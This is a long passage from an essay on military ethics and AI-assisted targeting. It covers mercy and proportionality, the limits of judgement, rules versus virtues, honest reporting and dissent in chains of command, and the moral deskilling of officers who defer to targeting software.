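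Zając argues that a soldier can be vulnerable without being harmless. Washing, eating and sleeping keep him fit to fight, much as cleaning a rifle keeps it ready to fire, and a soldier in the bath has not given up fighting. Anyone who spares him leaves other people to face him later, and they have not agreed to take that risk. Zając would regard mercy as going beyond duty only if the soldier who showed it bore all the added danger.

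A legal protection would also be hard to apply. Zając imagines a sniper watching one man clean a rifle while another showers. If the first man puts down the rifle and lights a cigarette, he might gain protection, but he might lose it if he looks out over no man's land while he smokes. The protection would also give soldiers a reason to pretend they hadn't noticed the enemy.

These are good reasons not to make mercy a rule, but weaker reasons never to show it, because the risk of letting someone go varies a great deal. Zając would reply that an unjust aggressor has no claim to have his life weighed against even a small risk to the defenders. Anyone who thinks an enemy conscript's life still matters will disagree, and better observation won't settle the disagreement.

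Wood and Rebera try to stay out of this dispute. They say in a footnote that their point is about AI systems' blindness to such circumstances, not about whether killing a naked soldier is permissible. But the two questions are hard to separate. If Zając is right, a system that leaves out the bath has left out nothing of moral importance. Their argument needs a case in which the missing detail clearly matters, and harm to civilians is a better one.

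### Weighing the farmhouse

An officer may choose whether to show mercy to an enemy soldier, but must observe proportionality. Suppose the software estimates that striking the truck tonight would kill an average of three people in the farmhouse. Waiting until the truck is on the open road tomorrow would put nobody nearby in danger, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it would get away, in which case its rockets would kill an average of five people in a town. The expected death toll is therefore 1.5 (0.3 × 5) if the commander waits, compared with three for a strike tonight. If the chance of escape were above 60 per cent, striking tonight would lead to fewer expected deaths.

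Software can do this useful arithmetic faster than any staff, but someone still has to decide whether the 30 per cent is believable and whether it is right to move the danger from the family to the townspeople. The commander also has to judge separately, as a matter of law, whether three deaths are excessive for one launcher, even if striking tonight would save lives overall.

Practical wisdom helps an officer recognise which facts belong in the comparison. Suppose the estimate of who is at home is based on ordinary nights, but tonight eight cars are parked outside. Software might count the cars, but an officer who knows the district may realise that there has been a death in the family and that the mourners will stay until morning.

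Compassion gives the officer a reason to ask about the cars before anyone requires it. It can also mislead, because the officer can see the family on the screen but not the townspeople. The officer has to remember that the townspeople are in danger too, which is one reason compassion needs practical wisdom to direct it. In defending empathy as part of a soldier's profession, Ethik und Militär's *Empathy's Role in Military Meaning* similarly observes that any virtue can do harm if someone takes it to an extreme or applies it foolishly.

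Restraint matters once the commander has concluded that the strike would be lawful, because the commander can still choose not to strike. In *Virtues and Rules in War*, Rebera and Wood (2025) regard restraint as part of practical wisdom, probably as part of the ability to judge proportionality. That is plausible, because a commander with restraint but no judgement would let the launcher escape every time.

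Rebera and Wood add some intellectual virtues to the list. They worry that soldiers will put too much trust in data from algorithms and too little in what their comrades, especially subordinates, tell them. They borrow the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of "testimonial justice", which roughly means giving speakers the credit they deserve. If a junior analyst says that the cars mean a funeral, the commander has to take this as seriously as an official-looking casualty estimate given to a decimal place.

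### Whether a machine could learn to notice

Wood and Rebera believe that no set of rules could capture what a good officer perceives. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, for whom a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for without applying a formula. The best argument for this view is that rules generally have exceptions. An officer could use a further rule to recognise them, but that rule will have exceptions too, so at some point the officer has to recognise an exception without a rule.

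Wood and Rebera also argue, in a parenthesis, that if these abilities could be codified, engineers could have coded them into the systems and probably would have. This assumes much of what they need to show. Such a program may not exist because nobody has tried to write one, or because no army wanted it. Part of the naked-soldier case has in fact been codified. Walzer quotes the code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in the American Civil War, which forbade firing on sentries except to drive them in. According to Walzer, wider limits of this kind have never lasted because they favour the larger and better-equipped army. They failed, then, for military reasons, even though people could put them into words.

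A more serious difficulty is that modern systems don't need explicit rules. Software learns to recognise faces from examples, though nobody can write down a complete rule for doing so. Wood and Rebera's own account of opacity depends on this, since the systems that worry them have learned patterns nobody wrote down. A machine might therefore learn moral perception even if it can't be reduced to rules. They reply in effect that designers can't train a targeting system on every factor that could influence a decision to kill. But nobody trains officers on every factor either, and presumably no instructor had told Graves what to do about baths, so both officers and systems should be judged by how well they handle unfamiliar situations.

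Software that describes images can probably recognise that a man is bathing. Teaching it how much the bath should matter is harder, because training requires examples with agreed answers. Graves's sergeant and Lussu's corporal faced much the same choice and decided differently. When an officer quietly decides against a strike, there may also be no record for a system to learn from. And if developers reward a system only for finding fighters, nothing in its training will teach it that the bath matters. These obstacles come from the data and the purpose of the system, and developers might overcome some of them.

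Wood and Rebera therefore assert, but do not show, that moral perception is beyond machines. A weaker claim still holds, and it is enough to justify keeping officers attentive. The system an officer uses may ignore something important, and nobody can list in advance what that will be. Wood and Rebera are right that people can be stopped by something they were not looking for, but this doesn't always happen. Trevelyan's companion saw the same man in the same sunrise and asked in a flat voice whether to shoot him. An army could test how reliable this ability is by showing officers and software the same footage, with a funeral or a school run in some of it, and comparing what each reports.

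Officers can also direct their perception at the software. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who reads subtle signs of what the animal is about to do. An officer who has worked with a system for months may sense that it does badly at dusk long before a test confirms it. But Wood and Rebera mention elsewhere that developers may retrain a system within weeks, which weakens the comparison. An update can change how a system behaves overnight without changing how it looks, and this doesn't happen with an animal. After an update, an officer's feel for the system could give them misplaced confidence.

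### What an officer can see on a screen

This perception helps only if the relevant details reach the officer. In a 2013 essay that Rebera and Wood discuss, Robert Sparrow doubts that they do. He argues that compassion is a response to a particular person in a particular place, and that drone pilots see only pixels or a profile compiled by an algorithm. Rebera and Wood reply that people feel compassion for strangers they will never see, hear or touch. Graves is a useful example here too, because he saw the bather through a telescopic sight.

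The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* describes what one pilot of a Reaper, an armed American drone, saw after a strike. The dead man's son came back to the body and began to put the pieces together in the shape of his father. The pilot, who had a son of about the same age, said he couldn't watch, asked another pilot to take the controls and left the cockpit. The video showed him enough to feel compassion, though too late to affect the decision. One pilot's reaction can't establish how most pilots respond, but it counts against the claim that a screen makes compassion impossible.

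Many officers who handle recommendations see only a name with a score beside it, or a set of coordinates, so they cannot spot signs of civilian life such as a washing line. The obstacle is the format of the file, and an army could partly remove it by attaching recent footage and a note of anything unusual at the site.

Augmented reality headsets raise a related problem because they display data on top of what the soldier sees. Wood and Rebera cite a 2024 article by Feuer, *Clothing the Naked Soldier*, that discusses the naked-soldier cases in relation to AI-enabled systems on such a battlefield. According to the Lieber Institute's *Augmented Reality Battlefield*, the devices must give soldiers enough data, and good enough data, to assess proportionality reliably whenever they can foresee harm to civilians. The institute also expects the devices to help greatly with verifying targets. If a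 headset had outlined Graves's German in red and labelled him "enemy combatant", the label would have been correct, but it might have drawn Graves's attention away from the bath. A designer could reduce this risk by leaving part of the view unlabelled, or by having the device describe what the person is doing as well as who they are.

### Judgement as a finite resource

Noticing and weighing what a recommendation leaves out takes effort, and Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a supply that is limited in any given period. Fatigue, stress and too many decisions use it up, and when it runs low, people overlook information and make dangerous choices. Rest restores it, so taking a nap is sometimes the sound military decision. A veteran commander may need little of it for a decision that exhausts a novice.

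From this they derive a rule for using opaque systems. By default, a commander should not use one. She should first consider simpler software that behaves predictably, then ask whether her subordinates or superiors have spare capacity. She should hand a task to an opaque system only if she would otherwise exhaust her capacity for judgement before making the necessary decisions.

Their example is a commander whose adversary is mobilising aircraft and ground units but has not yet attacked. She can manage the present threat, but she expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front or begins sabotage behind her lines. She could let a system analyse some of the surveillance data, or let one launch interceptors when certain conditions are met. She could also hand over the whole targeting process for incoming missiles and drones while handling other targets herself. Missiles and drones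 are sensible targets to hand over first because they carry no people, so it matters little if the system can't detect details such as the presence of a family.

The supply has no unit, however, and Wood and Rebera cite no experiment that measures it. They accept that a commander's self-assessment is highly subjective, and they rely on her honesty and her courage to admit her limits. But exhaustion weakens the judgement she needs to assess how exhausted she is. Wood and Rebera partly answer this objection by making superiors responsible for taking decisions away from people who can't make them well. An army could also use indirect measures, such as hours without sleep or the share of planted errors that a reviewer misses late in a shift.

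Wood and Rebera also propose that commanders review their own choices using an imaginary "judgment meter" that runs from 100 to 0. By their test, someone who has handed tasks to an opaque system should finish the day or the mission very near zero, and if they don't, they delegated unnecessarily. This is bad advice for anyone who faces surprises. Suppose the amount of judgement a day's decisions use up varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 15 points. A commander who plans to use all 100 points will run short on about half of her days. To run short on only about 2 per cent, she has to plan to use 70. She will then finish with 30 points on average and fail the test. Their rule for deciding when to delegate does leave room for a reserve, because it takes account of upcoming tasks, but the end-of-day test does not.

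The rule also has two versions. The first allows an opaque system if it clearly improves outcomes, while a later version allows it only if judgement would otherwise run out. Consider a system that warns when civilians enter the area of a strike. A well-rested commander should surely switch it on if it works, even though she has plenty of judgement left. Only the first version permits this, and the case for deferring to more accurate systems is a reason to prefer it.

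An analyst who relays recommendations makes no such choice, because the list is already on the Maven screen when they sit down. Wood and Rebera assign decisions about deployment to commanders at various levels, so their rule applies mostly to people above the analyst. It also assumes that handing over a task frees up people's capacity for judgement. Software that analyses images does free up some, but software that proposes thousands of targets uses it up. The analyst can ration their attention and report which recommendations are unchecked, but if the commander wants approvals anyway, the analyst's good judgement about their own limits won't be enough.

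### Rules or virtues for remote war

A written rule can spare an officer from having to work out the answer again for every target. Armies have traditionally relied on rules and codes of conduct to keep soldiers from using unlawful violence, as Ethik und Militär (2021) notes in discussing the 39 civilians whom Australian special forces killed in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016. Some philosophers think drones and other ways of fighting from a distance make rules even more important and the soldier's traditional virtues less important.

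Sparrow's doubts about compassion are part of a broader argument that these virtues have little place in a remote pilot's work. A pilot thousands of kilometres from danger needs no courage in the face of death and makes no sacrifice for comrades. Several people often decide on a strike together, so one pilot may be unable to show mercy. Rebera and Wood reply that soldiers also fear letting their comrades down or acting wrongly, and that loyalty can extend beyond immediate comrades to a regiment or a country. They accept that armies need new examples of the virtues but see no need for an entirely new set.

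In Rebera and Wood's reconstruction, Schulzke (2016) argues for rules because they reduce uncertainty and make different people act alike. Supervisors can also tell more easily whether someone followed a rule than whether someone acted from good character. Soldiers on a battlefield may have no time to interpret complicated rules, but remote pilots can often delay an attack without personal danger. Schulzke concludes that armies can fairly impose more rules, and more demanding ones, on remote pilots.

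Rebera and Wood answer that rules are only easy to apply in easy cases, where a person of good character would usually know what to do anyway. In hard cases, a rule needs as much interpretation as a virtue does. A rule that seems clear when everything else about the situation is unclear gives us a reason to suspect it. They also consider the objection that remote war divides a strike among separate teams, which need common rules to work together. They reply that armies have always divided the work between analysts, planners, lawyers and pilots, and that each of them still makes choices that a rule doesn't settle.

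This reply works against anyone who thinks that rules could replace judgement, but a simple rule can do more than the reply implies. An army could forbid strikes on any building unless a named person has examined an image of it from the past week. That rule takes almost no interpretation, and it would have given someone a chance to see the playground at Minab. A conscientious officer might have looked anyway, but the rule would also bind an officer who was careless or tired, or who assumed that someone else had looked. It would not help with the mourners at the farmhouse, where the image is recent and the difficulty is interpreting it.

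Rebera and Wood cite a case from Ukraine as evidence that soldiers can still act virtuously at a distance. In 2023, Ukrainian pilots used drones to hunt Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee, along his trench. He came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to strike. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred and ordered his capture, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian positions. The pilot who first made contact described Anitin to the *Wall Street Journal* as an enemy who had killed Ukrainian soldiers, but said, "I still felt sorry for him."

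Rebera and Wood claim in their abstract that drone pilots in Ukraine have "clearly demonstrated" the continuing importance of the virtues, which is a lot to conclude from the one case their article describes. The case is good evidence that a pilot can feel compassion through a screen, but weaker evidence against relying on rules, because the law already forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered. A pilot who felt nothing might have had to spare Anitin too. Compassion probably mattered because the pilots were unsure whether his surrender was sincere, which left some room for judgement. Ukrainian pilots also work close to the front and are in near-constant danger, as Rebera and Wood acknowledge, whereas Sparrow's argument is about pilots who face no danger.

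Rebera and Wood end up claiming less for virtue ethics than the example suggests. They concede that a virtuous soldier has no special advantage over a rule-follower in a real dilemma, where the answer isn't obvious to either. Both need practical wisdom, as does someone who judges acts only by their consequences, so they recommend that armies teach it whichever moral theory they favour. They also think that remote soldiers should meet a higher standard than soldiers under fire, because they are safer and have more time to think. That is fair to a pilot who can circle for an hour, but much less fair to an equally safe analyst who has 17 seconds for each target.

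## Objecting, refusing and reporting honestly

An analyst with 17 seconds for each target can still notice a problem. For example, a truck by a farmhouse may look like a launcher, but the photograph in the file is eleven days old. Noticing the problem helps only if the analyst acts on it, and keeping quiet is usually easier.

### What an officer can do with a doubt

In 2015 an American Reaper crew was supporting friendly troops who were clearing a village. A controller on the ground, who could see the drone's video, gave the crew a location and asked them to attack the fighters there. The pilot and the sensor operator doubted that these were the enemy, because the men seemed too well organised and had the wrong clothes and weapons. They checked with the controller "two or three times". He looked at the video again and insisted that the fighters were not his. The crew talked it over, and the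 pilot refused to shoot. Eight to ten minutes later, once the firing had stopped, the controller realised that the men were his own.

Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and philosopher, interviewed both crew members and tells the story in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2019). His account doesn't include the controller's side. The request also came from a person rather than software, so the crew had someone to question.

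The crew asked for confirmation, took time to talk and then refused. An officer can also pass the recommendation on with a note of their doubts, or report the problem after the strike.

Asking takes a few minutes and perhaps loses the officer some goodwill. How much it achieves depends on whom the officer asks. The controller had already judged the video, and his repeated answers added little to the first. For the truck, a call to scouts near the road would be more useful than a second look at the software's image match.

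Delay is riskier here because the truck may leave. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the truck belongs to a farmer, and a fresh image would reveal this four times in five. A correct strike is worth 1 and, as before, a mistaken one is worth −9. Striking now is worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.05, or 0.50. With the fresh image, the chance of a mistaken strike falls to 1 per cent, so striking is worth 0.95 − 9 × 0.01, or 0.86. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that the truck will still be there is above about 58 per cent (0.50 ÷ 0.86). That threshold would be higher if the launcher might fire during the wait.

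An analyst can note a doubt on a target file in seconds, without delaying the strike. "Image eleven days old, no second source" is enough. But someone has to read each warning, and a commander who finds one on every file will learn to skip them.

Refusal stops the strike, at least for the moment, but does the most harm if the officer is wrong. If the Reaper crew had been mistaken, they would have denied support to troops who needed it. Reporting afterwards comes too late for the family in the farmhouse, but it can get the data corrected before the same error leads to another strike.

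### What the law says about orders

A recommendation isn't an order, so a commander can reject the software's target, and a targeting officer can write "possibly a launcher", without disobeying anyone. The law on orders applies when a person with authority tells someone else to act, as when the commander tells the drone crew to fire.

Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. The American Manual for Courts-Martial lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a subordinate who disobeys takes a risk. The inference doesn't apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. Following orders is a defence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined,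 also rules out the defence for war crimes if the order was manifestly unlawful.

An order whose legality is merely doubtful is harder to handle. The subordinate can ask the superior to clarify it, but someone who refuses and turns out to be wrong may face a court-martial. The duty of precaution continues after the commander gives the order, so a drone crew that sees a child in the yard should tell the commander at once. If the commander repeats the order knowing about the child, it may have become manifestly unlawful.

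Some states give more protection to people who refuse orders on grounds of conscience. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court cleared a major who had refused to work on military software because he feared that it would support the war in Iraq. The court relied on his constitutional right to freedom of conscience.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders gives little help to most officers who handle recommendations, because an order to strike a truck listed as a launcher looks lawful. The fact that would make it wrong is somewhere in the file, or missing from it. These officers need less drastic options, such as objecting and reporting honestly, and the law strongly supports honest reporting. American military law makes it a crime to sign a false official statement with intent to deceive, so a staff officer should refuse to write "confirmed" for a superior who knows that it is false.

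### Why moral courage outlasts physical courage

Aristotle's account of courage suited soldiers in a phalanx, a tight formation that a man could break by being too bold or too timid. Olsthoorn observes in *Military virtues for today* (2021) that drone operators and cyber soldiers don't seem to need this kind of courage, but probably do need moral courage. *Ethics for Drone Operators* also questions whether drone operators need any physical courage, and Olsthoorn, in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, calls physical courage "by and large obsolete" where unmanned systems remove the risk.

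The philosopher Kirkpatrick argues that remote work can still call for courage because drone operators face risks of their own. Sparrow, in *Martial and moral courage in teleoperated warfare*, replies that people in professions very unlike a warrior's face the same risks. Moral courage remains relevant whoever is right, because it responds to danger from colleagues and superiors, whom a remote officer still has.

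Olsthoorn cites a case, recorded by Peter Lee, of an acting sergeant overseeing a Reaper team as it watched a Taliban target on a motorbike. Everyone else present thought the object on the back seat was a parcel. She insisted, correctly, that it was a child, risking her standing but not her life.

Software can make such a disagreement harder. A score of 0.94 looks more objective than an officer's doubt, even though people chose the training data and the threshold. The officer also can't question the software the way the Reaper crew could question the controller. And the officer is likely to be blamed more for wrongly refusing a target than for wrongly approving one. If the officer refuses to strike the truck and its rockets hit a town, the log shows who overruled the software, but an officer who approves a strike on a truck carrying melons can point to the score. Good judgement doesn't remove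 this risk, because even an officer who overrules the system only on better evidence will sometimes be wrong.

Moral courage doesn't make a doubt correct. The Reaper pilot would have needed just as much courage to refuse if he had been mistaken, so officers also need practical wisdom to direct their courage.

### What happens to people who speak up

In *Loyalty*, Olsthoorn and Blom-Terhell complain that much writing on moral courage ends happily, with the brave person esteemed or even promoted. One of their counterexamples is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who found American soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. He landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing civilians, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if the killing continued, and reported the massacre the same day. His superiors sidelined his career, he received threats for years, and recognition took three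 decades. Joe Darby, who in 2004 handed over the photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, had been promised anonymity, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld named him at a press conference. The Army had to move him and his wife to a secret location.

Both men reported crimes, but an officer who has doubts about a photograph usually isn't reporting one. A 2018 commission on the Dutch armed forces heard more ordinary complaints, and more than 75 per cent of the people who reported to it said that speaking up had led to worse treatment. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to approach the commission, and their complaints were about misconduct and professional integrity rather than targets, so the figure doesn't show how often officers suffer for questioning a strike. But officers deciding whether to speak up probably judge the risk by what happened to the last person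 who did.

### How "probably" becomes "confirmed"

An officer can mislead a commander without ever writing something that feels like a lie. Suppose the doubt about the truck passes through three levels of command:

| Level | What the officer writes or says | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst at brigade | "Probably a launcher, on old imagery" | Nothing |
| Targeting officer at division | "Probable launcher, imagery reviewed" | The age of the image |
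| Briefer at corps | "Launcher, confirmed" | The word "probable" |

The form at division has a box for the review date but none for the image date. At corps, the briefer has thirty targets to present and assumes that a file that has passed two levels has been confirmed, although the second officer only read what the first had written. Each change saves time and seems harmless. If the officers at division and corps each pass on a warning 70 per cent of the time, it reaches the commander only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

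Honesty in this work means giving the listener an accurate impression of the evidence as well as avoiding false statements. If nobody has checked a target since an image taken eleven days ago, the briefer would need to say so, and would first need to ask how old the image is.

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), both of the Army War College, studied how US Army officers came to sign false statements. They held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Most at first denied ever making a false report, but after about twenty minutes they started to describe "fudging" and "checking the box". One captain said that squads would pick their smartest member to take an online course nine times, once in each soldier's name. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone moved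 them.

The Army had made some false reports almost unavoidable. A 2002 study had found that company commanders had 256 days available for 297 days of mandatory training, so they could complete at most about 86 per cent of it. Admitting this was rarely acceptable. Wong and Gerras argue that repeatedly signing false reports made officers "ethically numb", until they no longer saw a false signature as a moral choice, which psychologists call ethical fading. Euphemisms encourage it. Distance does too, because ticking a box is easier than lying to a superior's face, and a report that seems to disappear into the bureaucracy doesn't seem to hurt anyone. Targeting adds another kind of distance. Filler describes AI as speeding up a long trend in which technology separates those who use force from those who suffer it.

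This evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey, so it can't show how common each practice was. Reassuringly, one officer said that people sent prompt and accurate reports when troops were in contact with the enemy or needed evacuation, because everyone knew what those reports were for. A target file might get the same care. But officers also described misleading reports from war zones. Some reports reused old accounts of incidents, and ratings of allied forces improved as the American unit rating them got ready to go home. A captain falsified a distance in a brain-injury report to keep a lieutenant with his platoon. Whether officers reported honestly depended less on the subject of the report than on whether they thought honesty would serve a purpose.

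A requirement to certify that a human has examined every target could fail in the same way. The ten reviewers described earlier could properly examine 1,000 recommendations a day. If the system produces 5,000 and headquarters demands a signed statement for each, 4,000 of the statements will be missing or false.

*Lying to Ourselves* is more than a decade old, and the Army may have changed since. But the problem was already long-standing when it was published. An Army study in 1970 had called inaccurate reporting "rampant", and officers from lieutenant to brigadier general had noticed it. In 2019 the *Washington Post* published government interviews about the war in Afghanistan. In one, a colonel who had advised commanders there in 2013 and 2014 said that staff altered data to present the best possible picture. He was describing the same period as *Lying to Ourselves*, so his account can't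 show whether reporting has improved since, and none of this evidence concerns AI.

### To whom an officer owes loyalty

Leaving out the age of the image may feel like loyalty to the analyst who has worked all night or to the commander who wants an answer. The Strategy Bridge's *Professional Disobedience* lists the loyalties of members of the military, which include peers, commanders, the institution, its core values, the Constitution, friends and family, and fellow citizens. The list doesn't include the family in the farmhouse, unless the core values cover them.

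Olsthoorn objects that the traditional military virtues serve colleagues and the organisation more than outsiders, and his objection applies even to respect, which sounds as if it covers everyone. He reports that the Dutch military published a code in 2006 with the sentence "I treat everyone with respect", and then explained that "everyone" meant colleagues. The US Army described respect as "trusting that all people have done their jobs". In a chain of people handling a target, such trust is likely to cause errors. The air-defence adviser on the *Vincennes* trusted his colleagues in this way.

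Olsthoorn and Blom-Terhell contrast the military oath with the medical one. A doctor's oath puts the patient ahead of colleagues and the hospital, while a Dutch soldier's oath promises allegiance to the monarch, obedience to the law and submission to military discipline. An army can't simply copy the doctor's oath, because it has to be prepared to kill people. But it could tell its officers that they owe a good target file to the people who live near the target.

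Group loyalty can deter troops from reporting abuses. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a colleague who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Olsthoorn and Blom-Terhell suggest that closer-knit units find it harder to report abuses, and that an outsider such as Thompson is often the first to see that something is wrong. In a headquarters, the outsider might be a legal adviser or a specialist in civilian harm, like those planners left out before the strike on Minab.

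Olsthoorn and Blom-Terhell also distinguish a moral dilemma, in which values conflict and no answer is clearly right, from a test of integrity, in which the right answer is clear but pressure makes it hard to give. A commander who must choose between danger to the family tonight and danger to a town tomorrow may face a dilemma. The officer who knows that the image is old but feels pressure not to say so faces a test of integrity, even if it feels like a conflict of loyalties. They admit that this distinction may be too simple, because many soldiers value loyalty themselves and don't feel it only as pressure from others. In this case, though, even loyalty to the commander is a reason to mention the image's date, since the commander will have to answer for the strike.

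### Hasselberger on courage, loyalty and prudence

Hasselberger (2024), in *Will Algorithms Win Medals of Honor?*, worries that wide use of AI may undermine the conditions in which soldiers and military leaders develop and practise the martial virtues and a commitment to the common good. He concentrates on courage, "deep loyalty" and prudence (practical wisdom), and asks which "technocratic" vices AI might encourage.

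An officer in this chain could easily pick up some bad habits. One is to treat whatever the system doesn't measure as unimportant, such as ignoring the mourners' cars because the system has no field for them. Another is to treat a completed procedure as a justification, and assume a strike is acceptable because every box is green. Wong and Gerras found something like the second habit in an army that was filling in slides and spreadsheets, so AI can't be its only cause.

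Hasselberger also worries that as AI takes over more military functions, the public may stop seeing the armed forces as a civic institution and start seeing them as an extension of technocratic power. Surveys could test this prediction. The state therefore has a reason to care about honest dissent even where it changes few strikes, because citizens have less reason to see officers as serving them if nobody in uniform ever questions the software.

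### Whether dissent makes operations slow and unpredictable

A commander has to know that an approved strike will happen. Troops under fire may die if each person in the chain stops to consult their conscience, and an enemy who learns that doubts cause delay can create doubts on purpose. The objectors in the Reaper story were also right, and articles about virtue are less likely to include crews who wrongly refused to help.

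The objection is right about vetoes. Suppose five people handle each target, and each independently would block 5 per cent of the sound ones by mistake. If any of them could stop a strike for good, together they would block about 23 per cent of the sound targets (1 − 0.95⁵), a loss few commanders could plan around.

A right to pause is much less disruptive. If each of the same objections delayed the target by ten minutes and then went to the commander for a decision, the average delay for a sound target would be two and a half minutes. Some targets would escape in that time, but the commander would know in advance how long an objection could delay a target. Ten minutes would also have been about enough for the controller in the Reaper case to recognise his own men.

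Keeping quiet about doubts doesn't make operations predictable either. A commander who is told "confirmed" when the evidence supports only "probably" will be surprised more often by what the missile hits. Armed forces have long accepted some independent judgement in return for better results. Before Trafalgar, Nelson told his captains that if they couldn't see or understand his signals, they could hardly go wrong by placing their ships alongside the enemy's. He was giving permission to fight, and armed forces find it harder to give permission to hold back, but in both cases the commander tells people in advance what to do when they can't simply follow instructions.

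### Making objection ordinary

Armies could train officers to speak up, but Olsthoorn acknowledges that much research in social psychology suggests situations influence conduct far more than character does. Critics reply that popular accounts of the underlying experiments ignore the many participants who resisted, and trained soldiers may resist better than students. Olsthoorn concludes that character and situation both matter. If so, armies should also arrange the work so that raising a doubt takes less courage.

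A log of who clicked "accept" doesn't show why they did. Requiring a written reason for every approval would probably produce copied text, like the reused incident reports that Wong and Gerras describe. Wong and Gerras recommend sampling and auditing for minor matters and reserving the officer's signature for important ones. A headquarters could ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals and whenever someone overrides a doubt. It could also keep each warning attached to the file until a named officer removes it and explains why. A briefer at corps would then need to do more work to drop the word "probably" than to pass it on.

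Anyone who handles a target's file could have the right to pause it once, for a fixed time such as ten minutes, without having to prove anything first. The commander could end the pause early by writing down a reason. Defence against incoming missiles would need an exception, because ten minutes is too long. For troops under fire, a shorter pause would be better than an exception, which would have taken the right away from the Reaper crew. Headquarters should count the pauses but not reward people for having few, because a unit that handles 5,000 targets without a pause either has exceptionally good software or has stopped checking the targets.

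Officers also need a way to report concerns outside the chain of command, because some doubts are about the commander and others arise after the strike. Since 1988, American law has prohibited reprisals against service members who take concerns to Congress or an inspector general. Darby's experience shows that a promise of anonymity gives little protection if a senior official can break it. Civil aviation offers a stronger model. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems, including many of their own mistakes, to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports.

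A protected report must also reach someone who can act on it, which the analyst's remark about the school in Minab did not do. A reporting system should attach the doubt to every file that uses the same data and tell the person who raised it what happened next.

An army could cheaply test in an exercise whether warnings reach commanders. It could put a warning about old imagery into fifty target files at the lowest level of command and count how many commanders hear about it before they approve the strike.

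## Whether officers who rarely decide can keep their moral skills

A commander can be warned that imagery is old only if an analyst has noticed. Many people now serving in headquarters learned to notice such things before software drew up the target lists. Their successors may spend whole careers passing on and approving what the software proposes, and it isn't obvious where they would learn this skill. This problem is called moral deskilling, and it is closely related to Hasselberger's worry about AI and the martial virtues. It differs from the exhausted judgement that Wood and Rebera describe because rest doesn't repair it.

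### Vallor's argument

Vallor took the idea of deskilling from Harry Braverman, who wrote in 1974 about automated machine tools and the machinists whose skills they made less valuable. Her argument has four steps:

1. Virtue requires moral skill.
2. People acquire moral skill by repeated practice, at first with help from others who already have it.
3. Automation takes over the decisions in which soldiers and officers used to get this practice.
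4. Supervising the software doesn't give the practice back.

Officers who relay or ratify recommendations still take part in the decision, so the argument applies to them only if its fourth step is right. Vallor defends that step partly by pointing to working conditions. Some systems give a supervisor a fraction of a second to veto a decision, and a person who oversees dozens or hundreds of machines may have less discretion than an air traffic controller. Her deeper reason is that a person fit to overrule a decision must have made many decisions of that kind, learned from the mistakes, and been corrected by people who were already good at making them. Once machines make the decisions, nobody gets that training. The machine can't serve as a model either, because it works too fast and too differently from a person.

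If she is right, the damage would appear late. The first officers to supervise a new system would do well because they had made the same decisions without it. An army could use the software for fifteen years, see no loss of skill, and discover the problem only when those officers retired.

Vallor also considers an algorithm, developed by researchers at West Point, that ranked the members of a terrorist network by their value as targets and tended to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral character officers would need to support an operation planned this way, or whether armies would trust them with "nothing more than ensuring informational integrity" as they passed the algorithm's decisions down the chain of command.

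Vallor argues that officers' moral skills matter even if software makes fewer mistakes, though she accepts that fewer civilian deaths must count. She compares moral skill to handicraft, whose disappearance people would regret even if machines made everything well. That comparison is unlikely to persuade civilians at risk from a strike, who would prefer the safer system. She argues more convincingly that soldiers who aspire to virtue are more likely to show restraint, can more easily live with what they have done, and can expect their society to welcome them home. She adds that rules of engagement will not prevent a disaster if nobody in the chain of command can apply them well.

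Vallor claims less than some of her followers do. She writes that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. Computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying to do harder work. An army can weaken moral judgement without any AI by giving officers legalistic templates and decision trees. In a later article, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she adds that the same technologies could improve people's moral skills, though so far they have rarely done so.

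### Deference as practice

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that what officers do when they no longer make decisions also forms their character. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, and people who repeatedly defer become deferential by the same process. Better software doesn't remove this danger, because officers have less reason to think when the system is usually right. Ringquist and Thompson don't conclude that officers should refuse the software's help, because an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence.

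The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" fits this description well, but the same clicks can come from different habits. An officer who checks the system's recent record before accepting is practising judgement about its reliability. One who accepts because the last forty recommendations were fine is getting used to not paying attention. Aristotle required a virtuous act to come from knowledge and choice, so what officers do before they click should matter more to their character than how often they click.

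Ringquist and Thompson also bring in *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will, which usually means acting against one's own better judgement. The term fits an officer who thinks they ought to open the video but doesn't because the queue is long, but not one who sincerely believes the video would add nothing. If deference becomes a habit, the second kind of officer is probably more common, and appeals to willpower won't help them because they aren't aware of any temptation to resist.

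Their article is a conceptual argument without measurements. They decline to say whether Israeli officers lost moral skill by using AI in Gaza. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), thinks that early signs of such a loss are visible there. Güneysu, who teaches law in Turkey, relies on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people come to take part in massacres. Kelman named three processes:

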